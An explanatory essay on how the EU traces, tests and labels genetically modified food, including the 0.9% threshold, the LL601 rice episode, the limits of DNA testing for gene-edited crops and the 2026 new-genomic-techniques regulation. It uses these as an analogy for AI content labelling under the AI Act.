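# EU rules for tracing and labelling GM food as an analogy for AI content provenance

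## Why GM food labels are compared with AI content labels

Genetically modified (GM) food and AI-generated content give lawmakers a similar problem. A shopper cannot tell from a bottle of soybean oil whether the beans came from a GM crop, and a viewer often cannot tell whether a picture came from a camera or an AI system. The producer usually knows. In both fields, the European Union (EU) requires those who know how something was made to inform people who cannot tell for themselves.

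The GM food rules date from 2003. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, to mark AI-generated content with a signal that software can read. It also requires deployers, who use AI systems for non-private purposes, to label some of that content with a notice that people can see or hear.

### What a GMO is and what triggers the rules

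The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as any non-human organism with a genetic change that would not occur through mating or the natural reshuffling of genes. Soybeans engineered to survive a weedkiller are a common example. Only things that can reproduce or pass on genetic material count as organisms, so the refined oil from those soybeans is not a GMO. EU law also regulates the oil, but in a separate category called "produced from GMOs".

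Traceability is the ability to follow a product and its ingredients through every stage of production and distribution. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1830/2003* (2003), each business that sells a product must tell the next business in writing if it contains GMOs or ingredients made from them. This lets authorities withdraw a product that turns out to be harmful and lets inspectors check whether its label is true. The label is the notice that shoppers read at the end of the chain, and its purpose is to let them choose what to buy.

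The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003* (2003) requires GM food to be labelled whether or not a test can find altered DNA or protein in the finished product, with an exemption for accidental traces of up to 0.9%. This is a process-based rule, because it depends on how the food was made. A product-based rule depends on the properties of the food itself, such as whether it contains an allergen. Two chemically identical bottles of oil can carry different labels under a process-based rule, but not under a product-based one.

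The United States at first took a product-based approach. According to *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, the White House and the agriculture department wanted to promote the industry and saw no reason to treat a tomato differently because of how it was bred. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found a longer-lasting GM tomato, the Flavr Savr, as safe as ordinary tomatoes. It decided to require a label only where a new food posed a safety problem, never because of the production method alone.

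A rule based on process needs a list of the processes that count, and people argue about what belongs on it. The 2001 directive exempts certain older techniques on the ground that they have a long safety record, including the use of radiation to create random mutations. Breeders who made one precise edit were not exempt until a 2026 law on gene-edited plants changed the position for many of them. Regulation 1829/2003 covers food made *from* a GMO but not food made *with* one, so milk from cows that ate GM feed needs no label. Anyone who drafts a disclosure rule for AI similarly has to decide how much machine involvement should require disclosure.

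### How the EU came to its GM rules

The EU had regulated the release of GMOs since 1990, but the subject drew little public attention until GM soybeans and maize began to arrive from the United States in 1996. GM beans made up about 2% of the American soybean harvest that year, and European retailers wanted exporters to separate them from the rest.

GM food arrived in Europe during the crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease", a fatal brain disease of cattle that turned out to infect people. In *The Looming US-EU Conflict Over Plant Biotechnology and Trade*, Van der Haegen (2002), a European Commission official posted to Washington, listed the scandals that shaped the European reaction: blood tainted with the AIDS virus in the late 1980s, BSE in the 1990s and dioxin in food in 1999. Each time, politicians had wrongly said there was no danger. Just over 100 people had died of the human form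 of BSE by then, and Van der Haegen quoted British projections of at least 150,000 more deaths. Those deaths never came, but the projections give an idea of how alarmed people were. GM food had caused none of these crises but was, as the Pew Charitable Trusts put it, "caught up in the general suspicion about food safety".

In 1997 some member states began to ban GM products that the EU had already approved. After October 1998 the EU approved no new ones, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would hold up approvals until the EU adopted rules on labelling and traceability. The demand for disclosure was thus part of a political bargain over reopening the market.

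Van der Haegen said that the blocking governments wanted to restore consumer confidence and had never relied on the precautionary principle for food. That principle allows authorities to act against a possible serious harm before science has settled whether it is real. Consumer confidence was low in the December 2001 polling cited in the speech, where 70.9% of EU consumers did not want GM food, 85.9% favoured clear labels and 94.6% claimed a right to choose. Van der Haegen also said that GM foods were probably safer than conventional ones because companies had tested them so heavily.

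This was a diplomat addressing a sceptical American audience, with strong reason to play down precaution. The legislation gives a mix of precautionary and other reasons. The 2001 directive is based on the precautionary principle, and Regulation 1830/2003 gives that principle as one reason for traceability. The stated reasons for labelling, however, are mostly about choice and honesty. Regulation 1829/2003 cites surveys in which large majorities asked for labels, consumers' ability to make an informed choice, and the need to keep sellers from misleading buyers about methods of production.

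The directive of 2001 required member states to ensure traceability and set the wording "This product contains genetically modified organisms". The two regulations of 2003 went further. One created a single approval procedure for GM food and feed and replaced assorted labelling rules from the late 1990s. The other set up the chain of written records. According to the European Parliament's summary of the traceability regulation, the United Kingdom, Denmark and Luxembourg voted against it, though Denmark and Luxembourg had demanded such rules in 1999. Approvals resumed in May 2004 with an insect-resistant maize, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

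### Who compares GMOs with AI

Most writers who compare GMOs with AI want to draw a lesson about public trust or caution. The AI Pulse essay *Genetically Modified Organisms*, subtitled "A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance", opens by describing an unnamed technology. American companies sell it after years of publicly funded research, most scientists think it is safe, some commentators warn of planet-wide catastrophe, and it appeared in science fiction first. The description deliberately fits GM crops and AI equally well.

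In *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union*, Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer (2024) ask why politicians take up a new technology as an issue. They divide the path to regulation into five phases: laissez-faire, awareness, politicisation, regulation and cool-off. They think distrust drives the step from awareness to politicisation. They note that nobody could point to a person whose health GM food had damaged. Distrust centred on American corporations, above all the seed company Monsanto, and French farm activists broadened the dispute to include globalisation and industrial control of agriculture. Guitton and colleagues see AI following a similar course, attracting worries about bias and privacy although it created neither problem. They argue that distrust was probably a cause in the case of AI in the EU, but claim only a correlation for the historical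 cases.

They argue that because trust has so many sources, a law designed to make a technology trustworthy is likely to aim at the wrong thing. The GM labelling rules were more or less meant to make GM technology trustworthy.

Others draw opposite lessons from gene regulation. In *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* (2025), Yusoff compares the AI Act with Australia's Gene Technology Act of 2000 and wants Australia to copy the latter for AI in health care. The Australian act has a process trigger, meaning that it covers any use of gene technology on an organism, and its risk assessment gives no weight to economic benefit. Yusoff regards this as the right way to handle a fast-moving technology with uncertain risks, and finds the AI Act too friendly to industry. In *Can AI regulators learn from the life sciences?* (2021), written for the law firm Bristows, Alex Denoon and Julian Hitchcock cite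 the EU's GMO directives as an example of regulating too early. In their view, the directives imposed excessive bureaucracy on precise gene editing, exempted random mutation by radiation and protected nobody. Yusoff judges regulation by safety, while Denoon and Hitchcock judge it by its effect on research and competitiveness, so the history of gene regulation cannot settle their disagreement.

Two further comparisons have more practical aims. In a Microsoft Research podcast (2025), the bioethicist Alta Charo describes how biotechnology oversight regulates applications rather than the technology itself, and a Microsoft manager considers what that could mean for AI. *Go Mobilize*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines the anti-GM protests for tactics that could help a campaign to pause AI development. It emphasises "trigger events", which shifted opinion quickly in Europe.

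Few works compare the labelling duties themselves. Writing about AI disclosure does mention food labels, but usually as a passing analogy with ingredient lists. The argument is that nobody has a universal right to know what is in food, but that for particular products the buyer's need is strong enough to justify the producer's expense. A British government briefing, which the law firm RPC describes in *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content*, offers a closer link. The briefing separates "process-based" AI labels, which explain how someone made the content, from "impact-based" labels, which flag content that could mislead or do harm. This distinction resembles the old division between European and American GM policy.

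### The right to know and Sunstein's objection

The argument over process-based labels is best developed in the American debate about GM food. In *Labeling GM Foods*, Leone (2016) defended mandatory labels against the common argument that there should be none because GM food is generally safe and labels would make people think otherwise. Leone first replied that a GM label could include a disclaimer, as some milk labels do. Milk labelled "rBST-free", meaning that the cows received no synthetic growth hormone, must also carry a statement that no significant difference has been shown between it and milk from treated cows. Leone added that many compulsory labels have nothing to do with safety. For example, orange juice from concentrate must be labelled as such, and imported olive oil must be labelled with its country of origin.

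This rests on a claim about autonomy. Leone argued that adults who want a plain fact about their food are entitled to it, and that withholding it because they might misread it is paternalistic. They may also want to know for reasons unrelated to their own health. Some object to the herbicides used on GM crops or to the concentration of farmland ownership. Others follow religious dietary rules and may want to know, for example, that one GM salmon carries a gene from the ocean pout, which is not kosher.

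In *On Mandatory Labeling, with Special Reference to Genetically Modified Foods*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied that a right to know does not show that a label is worth having, because the label's costs might exceed its benefits. On the prevailing scientific view, labels do not improve consumers' health, and many of the people who would pay for the information would do so because of mistaken beliefs about risk. Sunstein does not think such beliefs can justify a mandate, and the label may even add to them, since people tend to read a compulsory notice as a warning. He leaves room for precaution where there is a small or uncertain risk of serious harm, but not where the risk is essentially zero.

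Leone's disclaimer partly answers the worry about false alarm, but not the point about costs and benefits, and the orange juice example only shows that legislators tolerate labels of this kind. The herbicide example is also weaker than it looks, because a GM label doesn't reliably show what a farmer sprayed. The Sentience Institute reports that consumers in places with mandatory labelling are "more critical of the technology". This could be because labels make people suspicious, or because suspicious publics demand labels. Hostility was already widespread in Europe before the 2003 rules, which supports the second explanation at least in part.

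The case for labels is stronger for AI content, because the main worry is deception. On Sunstein's account, unknowingly buying GM oil does not harm a shopper's health. But someone who mistakes a synthetic video of a politician for a recording comes to believe something false. *Something AI Should Tell You* (Fisher, 2024) bases much of its case for labels on this risk. A camera responds mechanically to light, so a photograph is evidence that the scene existed. A generated picture can look the same without providing that evidence. Knowing how realistic images and sound were made therefore helps people judge whether to believe them, so Sunstein's premise that the label brings no real benefit does not hold for this kind of content.

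Fisher concedes that the accuracy argument for labelling AI content is weaker for text, since no device records the world directly in sentences and a true sentence is true whoever or whatever wrote it. For text, Fisher relies instead on the odd errors language models make, such as inventing citations without any motive a reader could detect. This argument will weaken if those errors become less common, and Fisher accepts that the case for labelling needs regular review as the technology improves. The case also doesn't cover obvious fantasy, such as a video of a cat sprouting wings, which fools nobody.

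Fisher's second argument, about expression, parallels the right to know. People would think differently of Picasso's *Guernica* if they learned that an AI system had produced it, even though the picture would be unchanged. They would be right to discount a political opinion that came from a swarm of bots, because bots have no vote. This resembles the kosher shopper's interest in origin for its own sake, but it is narrower than Leone's principle. Fisher sees no reason to label chatbot text that a person posts and adopts as their own, whereas shoppers still have a right to know about GM ingredients when the grocer vouches for them.

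Sunstein's other objection, that labels can mislead, may be more serious for AI than for food. A viewer might dismiss an accurate picture because it carries an AI label. Leone's remedy is hard to apply here. The FDA could assess GM food and support a general disclaimer, but no agency can confirm the accuracy of every synthetic image. Fisher also warns of the reverse mistake, in which people trust the labelling system too much and take unlabelled fakes for real. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, adds that people who see AI labels everywhere will stop noticing them, including the few that matter.

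AI labels also depend on how content was made, which doesn't determine whether it misleads people. A real photograph with a false caption can deceive, and an AI-generated diagram can be accurate. A label based on the production process gives shoppers the information they need to avoid GM crops. But viewers who want to know whether an event happened can learn from an AI label only that the picture doesn't prove it did.

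## How the EU traces, tests and labels GM food

EU inspectors can check whether food comes from a GM crop by reading the documents that came with it or by testing it for altered DNA. They can use the documents even when the food no longer contains DNA, and a test can detect GM material that nobody recorded.

### From the ship to the shop

Under the European Union's Regulation 1830/2003, an importer who brings a cargo of GM soybeans into the EU and sells it to a crushing mill must tell the mill in writing that the cargo contains GMOs and give the unique identifier of each one. The identifier is a short code for a "transformation event", the insertion of new DNA from which a whole line of GM plants descends. Bulk cargoes often mix beans from many farms. If a mixture will be used only for food, feed or processing, the importer may instead declare that use and list every GMO that went into the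 mixture.

The importer and the mill must each be able to identify, for five years after the sale, who supplied the beans and who received them. No business has to keep a record of the whole journey, so an inspector tracing a bottle of oil back to a ship has to go from each business to the one that supplied it.

The mill turns the beans into oil and meal, which count as produced from GMOs. It must still tell its buyers in writing that the oil and meal come from a GM crop. But it no longer has to pass on the unique identifier, so from this point the paperwork may not show which GM soybeans were used.

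The wording of the label depends on the product. A bag of whole genetically modified soybeans must carry the words "This product contains genetically modified organisms" or name the organism. Under the European Union's Regulation 1829/2003, a bottle of oil made from those beans must carry the words "genetically modified" or "produced from genetically modified soya". If a manufacturer puts the oil in mayonnaise, similar words go in brackets after the oil in the ingredients list, or in a footnote in print at least as large as the list's. Shops that sell loose food can put the notice on or beside the display.

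The requirement to pass on written statements ends when the product is sold to the final consumer. The traceability regulation applies to "operators", which it defines to exclude the final consumer, meaning a person who does not use the product in any business. A shop does not have to record who bought oil made from a GM crop, and someone who fries chips in that oil for guests at home does not have to tell them.

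Labels on refined oil depend on accurate records because the oil may contain no detectable DNA. If the mill leaves the GM statement off its invoice, testing the bottle may not reveal the mistake. An inspector would have to test the beans before crushing or compare the mill's purchases with its sales.

Soy meal often goes to farms as animal feed. Feed made from GM soy must carry a GM label, so a dairy farmer knows what the cows are eating, but their milk doesn't need one. The criterion in Regulation 1829/2003 is whether material from the GM source is present in the food, so food made with a GM processing aid, such as an enzyme that acts during production, is also exempt.

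### The 0.9% threshold

Harvesters, trucks and silos handle GM and ordinary crops in turn, and some grains stay behind. The 0.9% exemption in Regulation 1829/2003 allows for this. The limit applies to each ingredient, and the presence of the GM material must be adventitious or technically unavoidable. Both conditions must hold, as three examples show:

- A miller buys ordinary maize, and 0.5% of it turns out to be GM because a silo was not quite empty. The flour needs no label, provided the miller can show the authorities what steps were taken to keep GM maize out.
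- Another miller knowingly blends in 0.5% GM maize because it is cheaper. That flour needs a label, although a laboratory would get the same result from both bags.
- A chocolate bar contains 1% lecithin, an emulsifier that keeps the ingredients mixed, and all of the lecithin comes from GM soy. The bar needs a label because the share is counted for each ingredient separately, and this ingredient is 100% GM.

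In the first two examples, plenty of DNA survives, so a test can measure how much GM maize is in the flour. The test can't show how the maize got there, so that evidence has to come from the miller's purchase records and cleaning routines.

The 0.9% threshold originally appeared in the food regulation, and the European Union used the traceability regulation to add the same limit to Directive 2001/18/EC for products intended for direct processing. Thresholds for GM traces in seed were more contentious. Grossman (2005), in *Traceability and Labeling of Genetically Modified Crops, Food, and Feed*, reports that the European Commission proposed them but failed to secure agreement at a meeting in September 2004. Seed still needs monitoring because a trace can multiply in the field. German authorities tested 731 seed samples in 2025 and found GM traces in a maize sample, according to *Traces of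 genetic engineering found in maize sample during official seed testing*, published by VLOG, the German association for GM-free food.

The 0.9% exemption applies only to GMOs that the EU has authorised. For three years after the food regulation took effect, the law also allowed accidental traces of up to 0.5% of unauthorised GMOs that had already passed a risk evaluation. After that, food containing any amount of an unauthorised GMO was illegal.

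### How laboratories find GM material

Laboratories usually look for GM material with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA. A technician adds primers, short pieces of DNA that match the two ends of the stretch, and an enzyme copies the DNA between them. If the sample contains the sequence, the copies multiply until an instrument can detect them. In real-time PCR, the instrument tracks the copies as they build up, so the laboratory can estimate how much of the sequence was there at the start. For maize, comparing this amount with the amount of a gene that all maize plants carry gives the percentage of GM maize.

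Technicians can use PCR to find only the DNA sequences they know to look for, so the EU makes the developer supply the test. Under Regulation 1829/2003, an application for authorisation must include a method for detecting and identifying the transformation event, samples of the food, and control samples of the GM organism and its unmodified parent or the genetic material of each. The EU's reference laboratory then checks that the method works, and applicants contribute to the cost. Companies may not keep the method confidential or use patents to restrict its use in enforcing the rules. National authorities have access to a central register that holds the available DNA sequences and reference material for authorised GMOs.

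Danish inspectors use PCR in two stages. According to *Slutrapport GMO i fødevarer 2024 2025*, a report on two years of controls by the Danish food authority, Fødevarestyrelsen, its laboratory first screened samples for six DNA sequences that indicate GM material. One of them, p35S, is a genetic switch taken from a plant virus and used in many GM crops. When a sample tested positive, the laboratory ran specific real-time PCR tests to identify the GMO and measure how much was present. Screening can therefore flag a GMO for which the laboratory has no specific test, as long as it contains one of the six sequences. It is much less useful for gene-edited plants that contain none of them.

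The Food Safety Authority of Ireland's *GM food ingredients results 2024* includes an example of mixing, a coarse cornmeal sampled from a shop that contained six GM maize events. The table gives the level as "NQ", presumably too low to quantify, and marks the cornmeal as compliant. One of the six was NK603, a Monsanto maize that was among the first GM crops approved under the new regime. Grossman notes that the company applied in April 2001 and waited three and a half years for permission to sell it in food.

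### The LL601 rice of 2006

The system had more trouble with an unauthorised GMO. On 31 July 2006 Bayer CropScience told American authorities that LL601, a GM rice it had developed, had got into commercial long-grain rice. The authorities informed the European Commission on 18 August. According to the *Commission Decision of 5 September 2006 on emergency measures* (2006), LL601 was not authorised in the United States either, and the American authorities could not say how far it had spread or whether it had reached Europe.

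Traceability documents did not help here, because the traceability regulation covers GMOs that are lawfully on the market and sellers cannot declare a GMO they do not know is there. The authorities also had no validated test, so the Commission had to ask Bayer for detection methods and control samples. Bayer supplied two methods, which an American government laboratory validated together with the EU reference laboratory. For an authorised crop, validated methods and control samples would have been available before the first shipment.

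The Commission provisionally banned contaminated rice on 23 August and set out longer-lasting rules on 5 September. American long-grain rice could enter the market only with a report from an accredited laboratory showing that it contained no LL601. If a consignment arrived without one, the importer had to get it tested and hold it until the results came back. Importers paid for all this. Member states also took random samples of rice already on sale.

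By 11 September the European rice millers' federation had found LL601 in 33 of 162 samples, according to Mondaq's *Non-authorised GMOs*, a legal commentary on the affair. Dutch inspectors then found it in a batch with the new American certificate saying it was free of GM rice. In response, the Commission drafted a decision adding counter-tests to the certificates. The certificate may have been honest, since a sample can miss a few grains in a large shipment, but the authorities could not rely on the seller's test alone.

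The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) judged that eating long-grain rice with traces of LL601 was not likely to pose an imminent safety concern. The European Commission still acted, because EU law presumes that an unauthorised product is risky until its developer has shown otherwise. The Commission did not repeal the emergency decision until 2010.

Unauthorised GMOs still turn up. *2024, another year contaminated by illegal GMOs* (Meunier, 2025) reports that the EU's rapid alert system, through which countries warn each other about unsafe or illegal food, recorded 24 cases of GMO contamination in 2024, most involving GM rice. VLOG's *Focus on Contamination Risks* counts 10 notifications for 2025. These figures depend on how thoroughly countries check, so the fall may not mean that less illegal material entered the market.

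### Inspections and penalties

The EU leaves enforcement to its member states. The European Commission's *EU countries' controls* explains that national authorities check for unauthorised GMOs and for proper traceability and labelling. They inspect documents, check the identity of goods and sometimes take samples for laboratory testing. Each country sets its own penalties, which both 2003 regulations require to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

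Authorities sometimes test few samples in the laboratory. Denmark's Fødevarestyrelsen sampled 51 lots of food in 2024 and 2025 combined, mostly maize, soy and rice. Irish inspectors took 61 samples in 2024, according to FSAI's *GM Food Monitoring Results 2024*. With so few samples, the authorities probably rely mostly on businesses' own records and testing to ensure compliance.

Few breaches come to light. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2024), which compiles national controls for 2022, gives these figures for the EU and Northern Ireland:

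| Area | Breaches found | Administrative penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling of GMOs in food | 15 | 10 |
| Unauthorised GMOs in food | 7 | 4 |
| Irradiation of food | 85 | 63 |
| Novel food | 414 | 272 |
| Materials in contact with food | 3,095 | 632 |

The two GMO categories also led to eight legal penalties between them.

Fifteen labelling breaches in a year could mean that companies obey the rules, that shops sell few products that need a GM label, or that inspectors miss most violations, and the document does not establish which. It records nearly 348,000 GMO checks on cereals but fewer than 2,000 on any other type of food, which looks more like a reporting error than a real difference in effort. Belgium, Croatia, Latvia, Slovenia and Northern Ireland reported no breaches in any of the five areas in the table. Only 11 national reports included a statement on businesses' overall compliance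 with the GMO rules, and only three of those based it on an assessment of objectives and results.

The Commission also examines the national authorities. In 2022, its examinations on GMOs consisted of two fact-finding missions on products of newer gene-editing techniques. These missions produce no recommendations, so they put little direct pressure on a country with weak controls.

### Did labels inform choice or empty the shelves?

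By 2003, supermarkets had already made much of the choice that GM labels were meant to give shoppers. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*, a study for the Sentience Institute (Mohorčich, 2018), describes how the British chain Iceland Foods announced in the late 1990s that it would stop using GM ingredients in its own-brand goods. Almost every large European supermarket chain and food manufacturer followed. Supermarkets were a good target for activists because they competed fiercely, put their names on their own brands, and could not risk losing customers who doubted the quality of the food.

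The withdrawal came before the 2003 rules, so they cannot have caused it. But narrower EU labelling rules date from 1997 and 1998, and the prospect of printing "genetically modified" on an own-brand product may have given the activists more leverage. The current rules probably help to keep GM ingredients out of food. A chocolate maker that switches to GM lecithin has to disclose it on the wrapper, even if lecithin makes up 1% of the bar, while a dairy whose farmers switch to GM feed does not have to change its labels.

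So the labels have probably informed retailers' and manufacturers' decisions more than shoppers'. This suits people who want to avoid GM ingredients, who can do so without reading the small print. It is less useful to people who would buy a cheaper GM product, or who want to avoid milk from cows fed on GM soy. Sellers offer the second group voluntary labels such as the German "Ohne Gentechnik" ("without genetic engineering").

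The effect of labels on opinion is harder to establish. The political scientist Thomas Bernauer found that people under mandatory labelling are more critical of GM food, and Mohorčich thinks a mixture of correlation and causation most likely explains this. Opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece between 1996 and 1999. The first labelling rules and the BSE crisis came in the same years, so the timing cannot isolate the effect of labels. The gap in opinion between Europe and elsewhere may also be smaller than it looks. A review of 241 studies, reported in HortiDaily's *EU consumers less negative about GMOs than previously believed*, found that Europeans may have seemed more hostile partly because researchers asked them slightly different questions.

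The US state of Vermont offered a better test of whether labels frighten people. Its labelling law took effect on 1 July 2016 and required the words "produced with genetic engineering" or a similar phrase. A federal law overrode it within a month, but the labels stayed on many packages. In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) compared 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the country, collected before and after the labels appeared. Opposition to GM food in Vermont fell by 19% relative to opposition elsewhere, according to their main estimate.

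The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. On a scale from 1 to 5, average opposition in Vermont fell from 3.85 before the labels to 3.62 afterwards, while opposition elsewhere rose slightly, from 3.23 to 3.27. This is a relative fall of 0.28 points, or about 7%. The 19% figure comes from a model that also assumes Vermont and the rest of the country were following separate trends. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels, so the 19% includes a further rise that the labels are assumed to have prevented.

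The individual surveys give more reason for caution. Opposition in Vermont was 3.74 in March 2014, rose to 4.01 in March 2016, fell to 3.47 that November and rose again to 3.72 in March 2017. Much of the apparent improvement is therefore a fall from an unusually high point just before the law took effect. The two groups also answered different questions. Vermonters told telephone interviewers whether they supported or opposed GMOs in the food supply, while people elsewhere said online how worried they were that GM food would harm their health in the next two weeks. Kolodinsky and Lusk correct for a constant difference between the questions, but the correction fails if news about GM food affected the two answers differently.

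Purchase data suggest a smaller effect. Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues, in *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects*, found that Vermont's mandatory labels had no effect on demand in a market where many products already carried voluntary non-GMO labels. Sales of non-GMO products had risen earlier, while legislators were debating the law and drawing attention to the subject. This may also help explain why opposition in Vermont was so high in March 2016.

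Together, the Vermont studies are good evidence that a plain label won't scare shoppers away, but weaker evidence that it wins them over. Lusk's guess, which Wallheimer reported for Purdue University, is that people saw the label on brands they already trusted and concluded that GM ingredients must be acceptable. European shoppers had much less opportunity to react this way because their supermarkets had removed GM ingredients from familiar products years before.

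## Gene-edited crops that tests cannot tell from ordinary ones

An inspector who doubts the label on a bottle of soybean oil can test the beans the oil came from. This works because developers made the older GM crops by inserting a long piece of DNA, often thousands of nucleotides (DNA letters), at a random place in the plant's genome. Each end of the insert forms a junction with the plant's own DNA, and the same junction is very unlikely to arise twice. A PCR test that finds the junction therefore shows that the modification is present and which GM crop it came from. More than 250 maize varieties carry the insertion called MON810, and its junction identifies it in all of them.

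Gene editing often leaves no such junction. With CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, a breeder cuts the DNA at a chosen point, and the cell changes or loses a few nucleotides as it repairs the cut. This is a form of targeted mutagenesis. In a related technique, cisgenesis, the breeder inserts DNA from a plant that could have been crossed with the crop. Breeders sometimes use foreign DNA to get the editing tool into the plant, but they can breed that DNA out afterwards.

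A gene-edited plant may differ from its parent by a single nucleotide, and such changes also happen naturally. In *Detection of food and feed plant products obtained by targeted mutagenesis* (2023), the European Network of GMO Laboratories reports that 100 plants of thale cress, a small weed used in research, acquire a total of about 175 new single-nucleotide changes in each generation. Researchers have also edited rice to reproduce changes in a herbicide-resistance gene that already exist in natural varieties.

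### Finding a change and proving its origin

Inspectors may want a laboratory to detect a known DNA change, to prove that gene editing produced it, or to find edits that nobody has disclosed. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

A laboratory that knows the altered sequence can often design a test for it. The main difficulty is making the test react to the edited sequence but not to the almost identical original. Probes, short pieces of DNA that stick to a matching sequence, come loose when heated, and a single mismatch in a 25-nucleotide probe lowers the temperature at which it comes loose by only 0.5 to 3 °C. Fraiture and colleagues nonetheless developed a test in 2022 for rice with one added nucleotide, and it worked even when they mixed a little of the edited rice with ordinary rice, maize or soy.

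In 2020, Chhalliyil and colleagues published a test for a commercial rapeseed that detects the one-letter DNA change that makes the plant tolerate a herbicide. Weidner and colleagues then found that the test could also react to unmodified rapeseed under routine conditions, so the European Network of GMO Laboratories considered it unsuitable for official controls.

Proving origin is harder, because even a perfect test gives the same result for an edited plant and a natural mutant with identical DNA. To rule out a natural mutation, a laboratory would have to show that no other plant has the same change, but databases cover only sequenced plants, and new mutations keep appearing. The laboratories warned that a finding based on a non-unique sequence might not be "court-proof". Two companies can also make the same edit independently, and a test could not then show whose plant it was. Detectors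 of AI-written text have a similar problem, since a person could have written the same sentence.

Inspectors sometimes have other evidence of origin. A long deletion can join two stretches of DNA that were previously apart, and an inspector with a whole apple or a pure batch of seed can check whether it belongs to the variety that the developer edited. Pieces of DNA from the editing tool also occasionally remain in the plant. This evidence is much harder to use in a cargo of grain from many farms.

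Unknown edits are the hardest to find. Screening for common inserted sequences such as p35S does not help, because these edited plants contain none. Sequencing a plant's DNA reveals many differences from its relatives, but not which ones came from editing. If a company sells an edited crop abroad and publishes nothing about its DNA, European laboratories do not know what to look for.

### From the 2018 ruling to the laboratories' reports

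On 25 July 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether gene editing and other newer techniques share the exemption that the 2001 directive gives to older ways of causing mutations. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and others had brought the case, C-528/16, against the French government. The Court held that the exemption covers only older techniques that breeders had long used safely for various purposes. Techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001 fell under GMO law.

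A breeder who found a useful mutation after irradiating seeds could therefore sell the plant without GMO authorisation or a GMO label. A breeder who made the same mutation with CRISPR needed both, and also had to supply a test that identified only the edited plant, which was impossible if the two plants had identical DNA.

In October 2018 the Commission asked its research centre and the GMO laboratories what the ruling meant for testing. Their first report, in 2019, relied on theory because they had no experimental evidence. By 2023 they could draw on experiments such as the rice and rapeseed tests, and they confirmed their earlier conclusions. They added that one plant may have dozens of edits, which can separate when it breeds, so each edit needs its own test. The laboratories expected the number of tests to reach hundreds per species.

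The 2023 report concluded that testing to support traceability "is not considered feasible for all products" of these techniques, meaning that some products can be tested and others cannot. According to its summary table, long insertions and deletions are testable if they create a unique sequence, while changes of one or a few nucleotides are difficult or impossible to police. The laboratories would have to do the extra testing, so they had some reason to stress the workload. But their point that tests cannot distinguish identical DNA holds however much money or staff they have.

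A later report on yeast, bacteria and other microorganisms, *Detection of microorganisms, obtained by new genomic techniques* (Sowa, Broothaerts and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion. It was not independent confirmation, because many of the same experts worked on the 2023 report. Microorganisms are still a useful comparison because their genomes are small, so a laboratory can sequence the whole genome of a pure yeast sample and may recognise a known edited strain from its combination of changes. Sowa and colleagues concluded that tests can support tracing when an edit is known and unique, but that better technology will not distinguish identical sequences. Microorganisms also mutate quickly and can pick up genes from other species, which makes it harder to rule out a natural origin.

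### What Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 changes

A European Commission study found in 2021 that GMO law was "not fit for purpose" for gene-edited plants, and the Commission proposed a new law in July 2023. The European Parliament and Council adopted the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* on 17 June 2026. According to the Commission, it will apply from 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the existing GMO rules until then.

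The regulation divides the plants into two classes. NGT-1 plants count as equivalent to conventional ones, and all others are NGT-2. To qualify as NGT-1, a plant must meet these criteria:

- **Small edits:** With targeted mutagenesis, the breeder may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides at a time, or delete any number. Each protein-coding sequence may have at most three such changes, not counting those in introns (stretches of a gene that do not code for protein) and regulatory sequences.
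- **DNA from related plants:** With cisgenesis, the breeder may insert an unbroken sequence of any length from the crop's breeding gene pool, use one to replace existing DNA, or move or reverse a stretch of the plant's own DNA. The change must not interrupt one of the plant's genes, unless the resulting combination already occurs in the gene pool.
- **Total number:** The plant may have at most 20 changes per monoploid genome, meaning one basic set of chromosomes. Plants with more sets, such as bread wheat, may therefore have more changes.

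No foreign DNA from the editing process may remain in the plant. A plant is also excluded from NGT-1 if its developer intended the edits to make it tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance. Parliament asked for these exclusions, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The regulation's reasons for them are the risks of herbicide-resistant weeds, heavier herbicide use and harm to pollinators.

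Before selling an NGT-1 plant, the developer must submit its DNA sequence data and explain how it was made. EFSA has 30 working days to state whether the plant meets the criteria, and the Commission then has another 30 to prepare a decision. A national authority checks plants intended for field trials. Neither procedure includes a risk assessment. Plants bred conventionally from an approved NGT-1 plant keep its status without a new check.

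The two classes have very different duties:

| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Check against the criteria | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| Seed label | "NGT-1" and an identification number | GMO label |
| Food label | No GMO label | GMO label |
| GMO tracing through the food chain | No | Yes |
| Test supplied by the developer | No | Yes, adapted where justified |
| Use in organic farming | Banned | Banned |

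A farmer can see from the bag that wheat seed is NGT-1, but does not have to tell the mill, and the flour and bread need no GMO label. A baker who wants to avoid edited wheat will have to rely on suppliers who choose to keep records. A public database will list each approved plant, its developer, its new traits and a summary of the techniques used. It does not have to include the DNA sequence, which the developer may ask the authorities to keep confidential.

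Organic farmers cannot use NGT-1 plants, but accidental or technically unavoidable traces do not break the organic rules. The regulation sets no percentage limit for these traces, unlike the 0.9% limit for authorised GMOs in food. According to the regulation, this spares organic producers precautions beyond those they already take to keep out conventional crops.

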